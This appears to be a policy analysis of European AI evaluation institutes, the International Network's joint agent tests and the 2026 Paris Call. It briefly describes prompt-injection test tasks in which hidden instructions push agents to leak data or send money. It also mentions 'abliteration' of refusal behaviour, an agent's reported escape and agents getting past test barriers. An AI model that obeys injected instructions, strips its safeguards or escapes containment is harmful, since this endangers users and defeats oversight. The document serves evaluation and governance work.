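The Commission also wants closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which Henna Virkkunen called for at a conference this autumn (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The simplest form would be a network of European institutes, and it would not need a secretariat. French and German testers could agree, for example, on who examines which new model first. A formal network could spend more time on meetings than on testing, because France and Germany have barely begun and most member states have nobody to send. An international network already exists, but it includes countries with no interest in how evidence reaches the AI Office.

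Shared test suites would save more work, but a leak would spoil the tests for both institutes, and a design mistake would make both miss the same danger. They could avoid most of this by sharing the software that runs the tests and the rules for reporting results, while keeping most of the tasks separate. With a few common tasks, they could check whether their methods are comparable. If the same model solved 60% of these tasks in Paris and 30% in Berlin, the testers would know that their set-ups differed before they discussed the more important results.

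Pooled computing power would help mainly with models that anyone can download. Classified tests would also be awkward to run on a supercomputer that universities and companies share. Still, even a few reserved weeks a year would allow INESIA and DE-AISI to run longer tests of open models. For closed models, access is harder to get than computing power. The Action Plan mentions joint procurement by the Commission and the member states as one possibility, but a developer can still refuse to sell to a group of governments.

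The most ambitious plan is the evaluation capacity the Commission wants to establish in 2027. The Commission complains that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and it wants to offer developers a European option. The new body is meant to cover at least cybersecurity, build on member states' expertise and give early warning of risks. Europe will gain little if the body takes specialists away from INESIA and DE-AISI. It could instead give the two institutes work to do together, for example if Inria, LNE and German research centres ran it jointly.

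Such a joint body would have a clear advantage over a national institute because it would act as an external evaluator under the Code of Practice. Signatories would therefore have to send its available reports to the AI Office, and everyone would know this before testing began. But developers could choose another evaluator, and might do so after a few reports they disliked. The Commission plans to propose criteria for who may evaluate models under the code. Strict criteria would make it harder for developers to replace a demanding evaluator with a lenient one.

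## France and the EU as separate members of the International Network

The AI Office and INESIA already work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where France and the EU are separate members. If national institutes lead Europe to take different positions on technical questions, the network is one of the first places where those differences should appear.

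### How the network began

Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The network first met in San Francisco that November. France and the EU were two of its ten founding members, alongside Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

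The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists the European Commission and France separately. France signed it two months before INESIA existed, although the measurement laboratory LNE later wrote that France joined the network with the creation of INESIA. France could sign at that point because the network also accepts "government mandated offices" that work on AI safety. The same wording covers the AI Office, which is a regulator.

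Members planned to cooperate on research, testing and guidance, and to help other countries take part. They also planned to share results from their national evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each member decide which results to withhold.

The AI Office had some influence on the Network's drafting from the start. Together with the UK, it coordinated a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Members agreed that risk assessments should be useful for decisions, transparent, comprehensive, open to many participants, regularly updated and reproducible. These principles are too general for testers to use as instructions.

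Other members have a practical reason to want the AI Office in the network. CSIS advised the US government in 2024 that participating alongside the office would help it shape the safety norms that the office might apply, mostly to American companies. France's membership does not give other members similar influence over regulation, since INESIA has no powers over developers.

### Germany's missing seat

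Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement and were potential members at first, but in September 2024 the US government announced that Kenya would take the last place. The same ten members were still on the list the UK's AI Security Institute published after the network met in Seoul in July 2026, a month after Germany decided to set up DE-AISI. It is unclear whether Germany has since asked to join.

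In December 2025 the BSI went to Seoul for what dpa described only as an international meeting on AI safety standards. This was probably the International AI Standards Summit, which three international standards organisations held there early that month, as the network's own December meeting was in San Diego. The trip therefore does not show that Germany had a place in the network, and attending a standards conference gives a country no say in what the network publishes.

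For now, Germany is formally linked to the network through the EU. The AI Office can speak for the Union there, but it has no duty to present the BSI's test methods, and German testers cannot propose a joint exercise themselves. DE-AISI is supposed to work for common international standards, so it has good reason to want its own membership.

### Decisions by consensus and a new name

The United States was the network's first chair. At the launch, members still had to discuss its governance, its structure and how often to meet, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* from NIST, the US standards agency. The mission statement contains no voting rules, and members' later publications describe their common positions as consensus. For example, when participants could not agree on how flexible test report templates should be, they published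 this as an open question.

If the network does work by consensus, a second European seat gives Europe another chance to object to a text and more people who can help write one, but it does not double Europe's votes. France and the Commission could still weaken each other by objecting to different parts of the same proposal.

Members confirmed the present name in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK became the network's coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected the network's evolving priorities and the need for evaluation science to keep up with AI. The new name drops the word "safety", which the trade publication MLex highlighted in its headline, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

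US policy may help explain the new name. The Trump administration had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". But Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and neither government has said that Washington asked for the network's new name.

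The network's narrower focus on measurement suits members that disagree about regulation, but makes it a less natural place to discuss what a government should do about a dangerous test result.

### Fraud and leaked data in nine languages

The network has run three joint tests. The US, the UK and Singapore led a pilot in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which covered academic knowledge, several languages and whether the model invented facts missing from a text it had been given. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes another exercise, which Singapore, Japan and the UK led for the Paris summit in February 2025. That exercise compared models across languages and included cybersecurity tasks.

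The third exercise, whose findings the network published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the participants were more interested in learning how to test agents than in how particular models performed, so they kept the models anonymous. The list of participants includes every member except the US, though the testers used American software for some tasks.

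Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested a large closed model and a smaller model that anyone can download, each on 156 tasks per language. The languages were English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents had simulated tools, so they could appear to send an email or transfer money without affecting anyone.

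In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a third party. The agent had to ignore that instruction without refusing the request. The remaining tasks were harmless requests that needed care, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password.

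The large model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. The smaller one passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. The best rates in the network's previous exercise, which used ordinary conversations, were about 99%. The models and subjects were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that safeguards built for chat may not be enough for agents.

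In this part of the exercise, France contributed tasks from AgentDojo, an existing set of tests for hidden instructions, translated the material into French and judged the agents' answers in French. The large model did worse in French than in English, passing 51% of the tasks in French. The smaller model did better in French, passing 35% compared with 24% in English. With 156 tasks, a result of 35% has a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points either way from random variation alone. The testers also ran each combination of model and language only once.

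The French team questioned the overall pass rate as a measure. An agent that refused every request would pass all the harmful tasks and fail all the harmless ones, so its score would depend on the mix of tasks. The team recommended looking at each type of task separately.

It also tried to determine whether an agent had behaved safely or had merely failed to use its tools. In Canada's tests, both models seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but they also failed more often to operate tools. The Canadian testers concluded that the models were probably less capable rather than more careful and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

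Two other AI models graded the agents, and people checked the grades. The better grader disagreed with the human judges in 23% of cases on average, and the other in 28%. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and both graders classified the request as harmless.

The original instructions for the AI grader had it work out whether the user's request was malicious, which the testers already knew. France rewrote them to remove this step and have the grader check whether any tools had failed. France tried the new instructions in a complete run of the tests on a model it hosted itself. This is modest evidence of testing capacity, because France had the people and computers to change an international test and run it independently.

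Seah and colleagues list the contributors' names but not their employers, so it is unclear how much of the French work each of INESIA's four members did.

### The AI Office's part in the cybersecurity tests

The UK led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with the AI Office and Australia. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says that the office contributed "deep technical expertise". AI Office staff also helped analyse the records of the agents' actions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*.

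The testers used two models that anyone can download, called Model E and Model F in the report, so the AI Office did not need a developer's permission. The agents attempted 40 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench, a difficult public collection, and 79 mostly easier ones from another public collection, Intercode. They had ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A full round with one model therefore involved 1,190 attempts and could use almost 3 billion tokens.

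In one set of runs with the standard instructions, Model E solved about 67% of the Intercode tasks and Model F about 57%. On Cybench, they solved about 10% and 8%. The three members then changed one setting at a time, such as the instructions, the tools or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no additional successes. Model E often used up its tokens repeating a plan that had already failed, while Model F tended to give up early. This result is a poor guide for testing newer models, since Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

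Repeating the tests was more useful. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so trying each task only once would have given unreliable results. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, and five more made little difference.

The testers also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages suggested that technical problems affected 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. More capable models might have found a way around these problems, but the scores probably understate what both models could do.

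The published conclusions also mistakenly swap the findings for Models E and F. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was hardly affected. Model E's average score on the Intercode tasks fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. UK AISI repeats the mistake in its summary. The error does little practical harm because the models are anonymous, but it shows why other institutes need the detailed results as well as the recommendations.

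The exercise is good evidence that the AI Office could run a large set of agent tests a year before its enforcement powers began. It is weaker evidence that the office could find the limits of a frontier model, because the models and tasks were public and the training data may have included some solutions. No fourth joint test was publicly known by early December 2026. The network has recently put more effort into written guidance.

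### What members agreed in February 2026

In February 2026 the network published a list of agreed principles and unresolved questions from the San Diego meeting and members' other work. The list appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and choose settings that suit the purpose. For example, testing the most a model can do takes more work on instructions and tools than testing its everyday performance. Evaluators should look for faults in their results even when resources are limited, report each evaluation separately, and explain the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. They should also state how uncertain the results are and consider different languages and cultures.

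Members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. They also had not decided what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test complete AI systems as well as models.

Several of these questions matter to the AI Office, which needs a good way to test complete systems and to know how much a national institute can reveal about a dangerous capability. INESIA's descriptions of its December tests are brief and omit scores and model names. They fall short of the agreed principles on transparency and uncertainty, though the need for secrecy may justify some of the gaps.

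Members then wrote papers on some of the questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore covered complete systems, Canada covered information sharing and INESIA covered priorities. INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then run a quick test and continue only if it finds something worth investigating.

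The network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for the Seoul meeting. The document covers tests that software can score, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes tests of agents, attempts to get around safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people, which make up much of what a security institute most wants to measure.

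The guidance would not fully prevent INESIA and the AI Office from publishing different scores for the same model, even if both followed it. It recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but lets them adapt instructions and settings to each model when they want to find out the most it can do. This is sensible, because instructions that suit one model may work badly for another. But since the two bodies could choose different settings, they would need to publish them.

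### Did the two seats divide Europe?

In the third joint test, France worked on fraud, leaked data and the French language, while the AI Office worked on cybersecurity. They do not appear to have duplicated each other's work, and the exercise would have had less European expertise if either had not taken part.

This does not prove France needed its own seat. The Commission could have invited French experts to join an EU team, which could also have included speakers of German, Polish or Spanish. Apart from English, French was the only official EU language in the exercise. A French seat does not solve this problem for people who use AI agents in the EU's other languages.

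The papers on open questions are somewhat better evidence for separate seats for France and the EU. INESIA wrote one of the three papers that the AI Security Institute lists, and the AI Office wrote none. The office was short of staff and preparing to enforce the Act, so a second European member could contribute when the office was busy. The French advice to begin with quick tests is also compatible with EU policy, provided developers do not treat it as permission to stop there. According to NAAIMES, the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results are valid within the test and outside it.

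The network's mission statement and February list record no disagreement between France and the AI Office, but this is weak evidence of unity because neither document attributes a position to a particular member. For example, the February list records that participants did not agree about report templates, but not whether France and the Commission were on the same side. Published photographs and attendance lists add little. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that the Commission and France attended the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, but not what either said.

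Because the meetings are closed, outsiders cannot know which proposals members dropped before publication or whether France and the EU had agreed a position beforehand. Closed meetings let testers admit mistakes more freely, but members could publish who proposed a text and who had reservations without revealing anything confidential.

Europe's larger problem may be that others write the first draft. The guidance uses NIST's document on automated tests as its main starting point and refers to it repeatedly, while the passage on the EU's Code of Practice is in a footnote. NIST had already said that the consensus in San Diego reflected much of CAISI's own work. Starting from the American text is reasonable if it is good, and NIST has long experience of measurement. Still, this suggests that a well-prepared draft brings more influence than an additional seat.

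### How Europe shares seats on food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, has a clearer arrangement. The EU has been a member alongside its own member states since 2003. Before each meeting, the EU declares for every agenda item whether it or its member states are responsible for the subject, and which of them will vote. The EU and its member states cannot both vote on the same item. When the EU votes, it has as many votes as it has member states present.

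Officials from the Commission and the member states prepare common positions in Brussels and meet again during the negotiations if a proposal changes. National experts can still speak. For example, a Danish food scientist can explain a test for bacteria without other countries wondering whether Denmark and the EU want different standards.

The G7 is less formal. France, Germany and Italy are members, the EU also takes part, and the leaders agree on their statements by consensus. No G7 rule divides subjects between the EU and its three member states, so they have to coordinate beforehand if they want to take a common position.

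EU law also limits how far a member state can act independently. In 2005 Sweden proposed an international ban on PFOS, a persistent chemical used in firefighting foam, under a treaty that both Sweden and the EU had joined. The EU had a common strategy not to propose the ban at that time, and its Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Sweden had broken its duty of loyal cooperation.

France has more freedom in the International Network, because the network's guidance is not binding and national security remains a national responsibility. The duty could still matter if France used its seat to oppose a test method that the Commission had adopted to enforce the AI Act.

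The network could easily copy the Codex list of responsibilities, though it does not need the voting rules. The AI Office could lead on methods that developers use to comply with the AI Act, and France could lead on threats to national security, but both could still contribute elsewhere. A short list before each meeting would be enough while there are only two European members. The list would become more useful if Germany or the Netherlands joined, because other members might then object to the growing number of European seats, especially if the Europeans had not agreed among themselves.

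## Who signed the Paris Call of November 2026

France can also influence how other countries test AI by calling its own meetings, without a seat in an international body. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives, researchers and other experts, some at the Élysée Palace and some by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration that governments and companies both signed. The longest published list of signatories has nine governments, three of them from the EU. Neither Germany nor the EU itself is on it.

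### The meeting at the Élysée

The meeting took place on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international problems. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had reported that Macron was inviting practitioners, researchers and people from industry. This mix of guests helps explain why the declaration contains separate promises for policymakers and developers.

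Macron named three priorities afterwards, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on them, but the United States did not sign the call, even though Bessent took part.

### Three commitments

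The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would build on existing ones and cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The text also gives the International Network, of which France and the EU are separate members, a role in making test results easier to compare.

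The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The repository could hold test tools, risk assessments, stress test results and protocols for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The standard format would be most useful if it included each test's settings, such as the token limit. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive", so each signatory can decide what to withhold.

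The second commitment concerns accountability. Signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, along with independent outside evaluation. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

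The third commitment is about incidents and early warning. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also see value in classifying incidents the same way and quickly sharing information about serious ones among companies, among governments and between the two. The wording on a body that might organise this is much weaker, and the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

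### A list that grew within a day

The first reports named six countries. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. By the next morning, the Dutch government had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to its list. Some press reports that evening still named only the original six. No list with more than these nine countries is publicly known.

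The companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has the same nine plus the Japanese developer Sakana AI, whose absence from the later Dutch list has not been publicly explained. The Canadian list also includes four civil society signatories: LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; SaferAI; AI Safety Connect; and Ifri, a French institute for international relations. The Dutch list has no civil society category, so their absence from it probably means little.

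Google, Meta and China did not sign. This leaves a large gap in a framework for frontier models, because Google's Gemini models are among the most capable and several Chinese developers release strong models that anyone can download.

Companies from two EU countries signed although their governments did not. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, is German, and Domyn is Italian.

### Germany and the Commission

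Neither Germany nor the European Commission is on the list of signatories, and neither has publicly explained why. It is not publicly known whether they attended the meeting or were invited to sign. The declaration's heading mentions only heads of state and government and company chiefs, and the Commission's president is none of these. But the heading would have been easy to change, and think tanks also signed.

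The events of September are a good reason not to assume that the missing names reflect a dispute. On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the Commission published a similar appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). (Press reports of 21 countries probably count Finland twice, because both its president and its prime minister signed.) The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed it, but France did not. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* called the French absence particularly visible but warned readers not to confuse a missing signature with opposition. Seven weeks after the appeal, France signed a declaration that cites it by name as part of its groundwork.

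The same caution should apply to Germany and the Commission in November. Both had already signed on to firmer demands than those in the Paris text. Von der Leyen also called for "pacing" frontier models that month, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Commission may also have stayed away from a joint declaration with developers because it was asking two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, about their incidents at the time. This is a guess, as the Commission has not said so.

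Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two countries signed an agreement at a Franco-German Council of Ministers, under which INESIA and DE-AISI are to cooperate with both countries' ministries. The agreement makes it less likely that Germany is missing from the list of signatories because of a general dispute with France over AI safety, but it doesn't explain the absence.

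The two appeals show that Europe is poorly coordinated rather than openly divided. Eight EU states signed the September appeal at its launch: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Only Finland and the Netherlands signed both appeals, and 18 of the 27 member states signed neither.

The International Network's members are just as divided. Canada signed both texts. France, Japan and the UK signed only the Paris one, while Australia, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed only the September one. South Korea and the United States signed neither. The Paris Call expresses the hope that the network will help make results comparable, which would mean six of its ten members working on a commitment they did not make.

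### What it adds to the AI Act

Several of the declaration's promises repeat what the AI Act already requires, such as evaluating models and reporting serious incidents, though the declaration does not mention the Act. A promise by OpenAI or Anthropic to do these things therefore adds little within the EU, but it adds more in countries such as Canada and Japan, where the Act does not apply.

The promise on shutdowns goes further than the Act. In Paris, developers promised to be able to restrict, pause or shut down a model while they were still training it or using it only in-house. The Commission's powers to restrict or withdraw a model apply to models on the market, and the Act requires something like a stop button for high-risk systems. The Paris text therefore clearly covers a case like the escape of OpenAI's agent in July, which the Act may not cover.

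But the promise covers only operations the developer controls. A company can switch off its own servers but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. For these open models, the declaration only asks developers to acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", in which someone finds the pattern of internal activity that makes a model refuse requests and edits the model's weights to remove it. The Act is stricter because it requires providers of open models with systemic risk to reduce the risks.

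The incident provisions are broader than the Act's but less firm. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The Paris text also covers "precursor signals", which would include near misses, such as an agent getting past two of the three barriers around a test and stopping at the last one. Other developers would want to know about that before their own agents tried the same thing. However, the signatories set no deadline for sharing such information and named nobody to receive it.

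Publishing results would also be new, because the reports that developers send the AI Office under the Code of Practice are not automatically public. A shared repository would help small countries that have no testers, if the institutes put useful results in it. ANSSI's summary of INESIA's tests a month later included no scores, so France has yet to show how much it is willing to publish. The omission did not break France's promise, because the standard format did not exist yet.

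The Paris text is weaker than the September appeal on outside evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, says the appeal demanded mandatory testing before a model's launch, with assessment by outside experts who have sufficient access. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices, so a developer could keep its present arrangements and still claim to comply. An institute such as DE-AISI could cite the text when seeking pre-deployment access, but could not use it to require that access.

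### Whose "competent national authorities"?

The reference to national authorities fits the EU badly because only the Commission can enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Read literally, the declaration calls for developers to follow standards from French, Finnish and Dutch bodies that have no power to enforce them.

The wording was probably a compromise among countries with very different laws. It can also be read as consistent with the Act, since a French authority could "recognise" the EU's standards as its own. But the signatories could have avoided the problem by writing "competent authorities", or by adding "or regional" after "national", much as the September appeal addresses "regional organisations" alongside governments. If the Commission had helped draft the text, it would probably have asked for such a change. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the Commission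 wasn't involved, because drafters can miss things even when all parties take part.

A second, more important ambiguity in the text is whether a developer answers to the authorities of its home country or to those of every country where it sells its model. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are all American, and the United States did not sign. If they answered only to their home authorities, the promise they made in Paris would depend on standards set by the US government. The AI Act settles the question in the EU, because it applies to any provider that puts a model on the EU market.

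### Does the call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA, which had also signed the open letter on enforcing the AI Act, said the call lacks teeth. The text supports this criticism, since it contains no deadlines or penalties and does not specify who will check whether the signatories keep their word. Stanciuc also points out that the call sets no shared risk limits. Such a limit might bar developers from releasing a model that can take over a power station's control equipment until outside testers have confirmed that its safeguards work. Without such limits, each company decides for itself when a model is too dangerous.

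The Canadian version calls for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to this list. But none of the three commitments explains how anyone would verify, for example, that a company can shut down a model it uses only internally.

The signatories' case is based on who was involved. The declaration states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone. The September appeal asked more of companies, but no company signed it. In Paris, three of the most important American developers accepted obligations in their own names, and governments and journalists can now hold them to these. SaferAI, which has pressed the Commission to use its enforcement powers early, also signed, evidently considering the text a worthwhile first step.

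CeSIA is right that the declaration lacks enforcement, but this matters less in the EU, where a developer that sells a frontier model is subject to the AI Act whether or not it keeps its Paris promises. It matters most for models that a company has not yet released. The declaration's promise on these models goes furthest beyond the Act and is the hardest for outsiders to check.

### France as host of a mixed coalition

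France did not speak for the EU. It had no publicly known mandate from the other member states, and six of the nine governments on the list are outside the Union. The text also does not promote the EU's own methods. It lists earlier initiatives from the G7, the Seoul summit and the UN, but not the AI Act or its Code of Practice, although the code is the most detailed set of rules for frontier models that several of the signatory companies have accepted.

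Macron acted for France by hosting a coalition that ranged from Bahrain to Microsoft. This gave France a text associated with Paris and a reason for the leading developers to deal with the Élysée directly, neither of which it could have obtained by signing the September appeal. The Paris Call also brought in Japan and the UK, which had not signed in September. Europe benefits too, because the UK institute has experience in testing.

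INESIA's expertise played no visible part in the Paris Call. The declaration names the International Network but not INESIA, which did not present its tests until four weeks later. INESIA's specialists may well have advised on the passages about comparable results, since the institute has contributed to the network's work on methods, but there is no public record of this. France's influence at the meeting came from Macron's ability to bring presidents and chief executives together. INESIA could have a larger role in the follow-up, for example by proposing the standard format or offering to run the repository, for which the declaration names no host.

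Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the UK wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency. Germany and the EU did not sign the Paris Call, but both are G20 members and could help write those norms.
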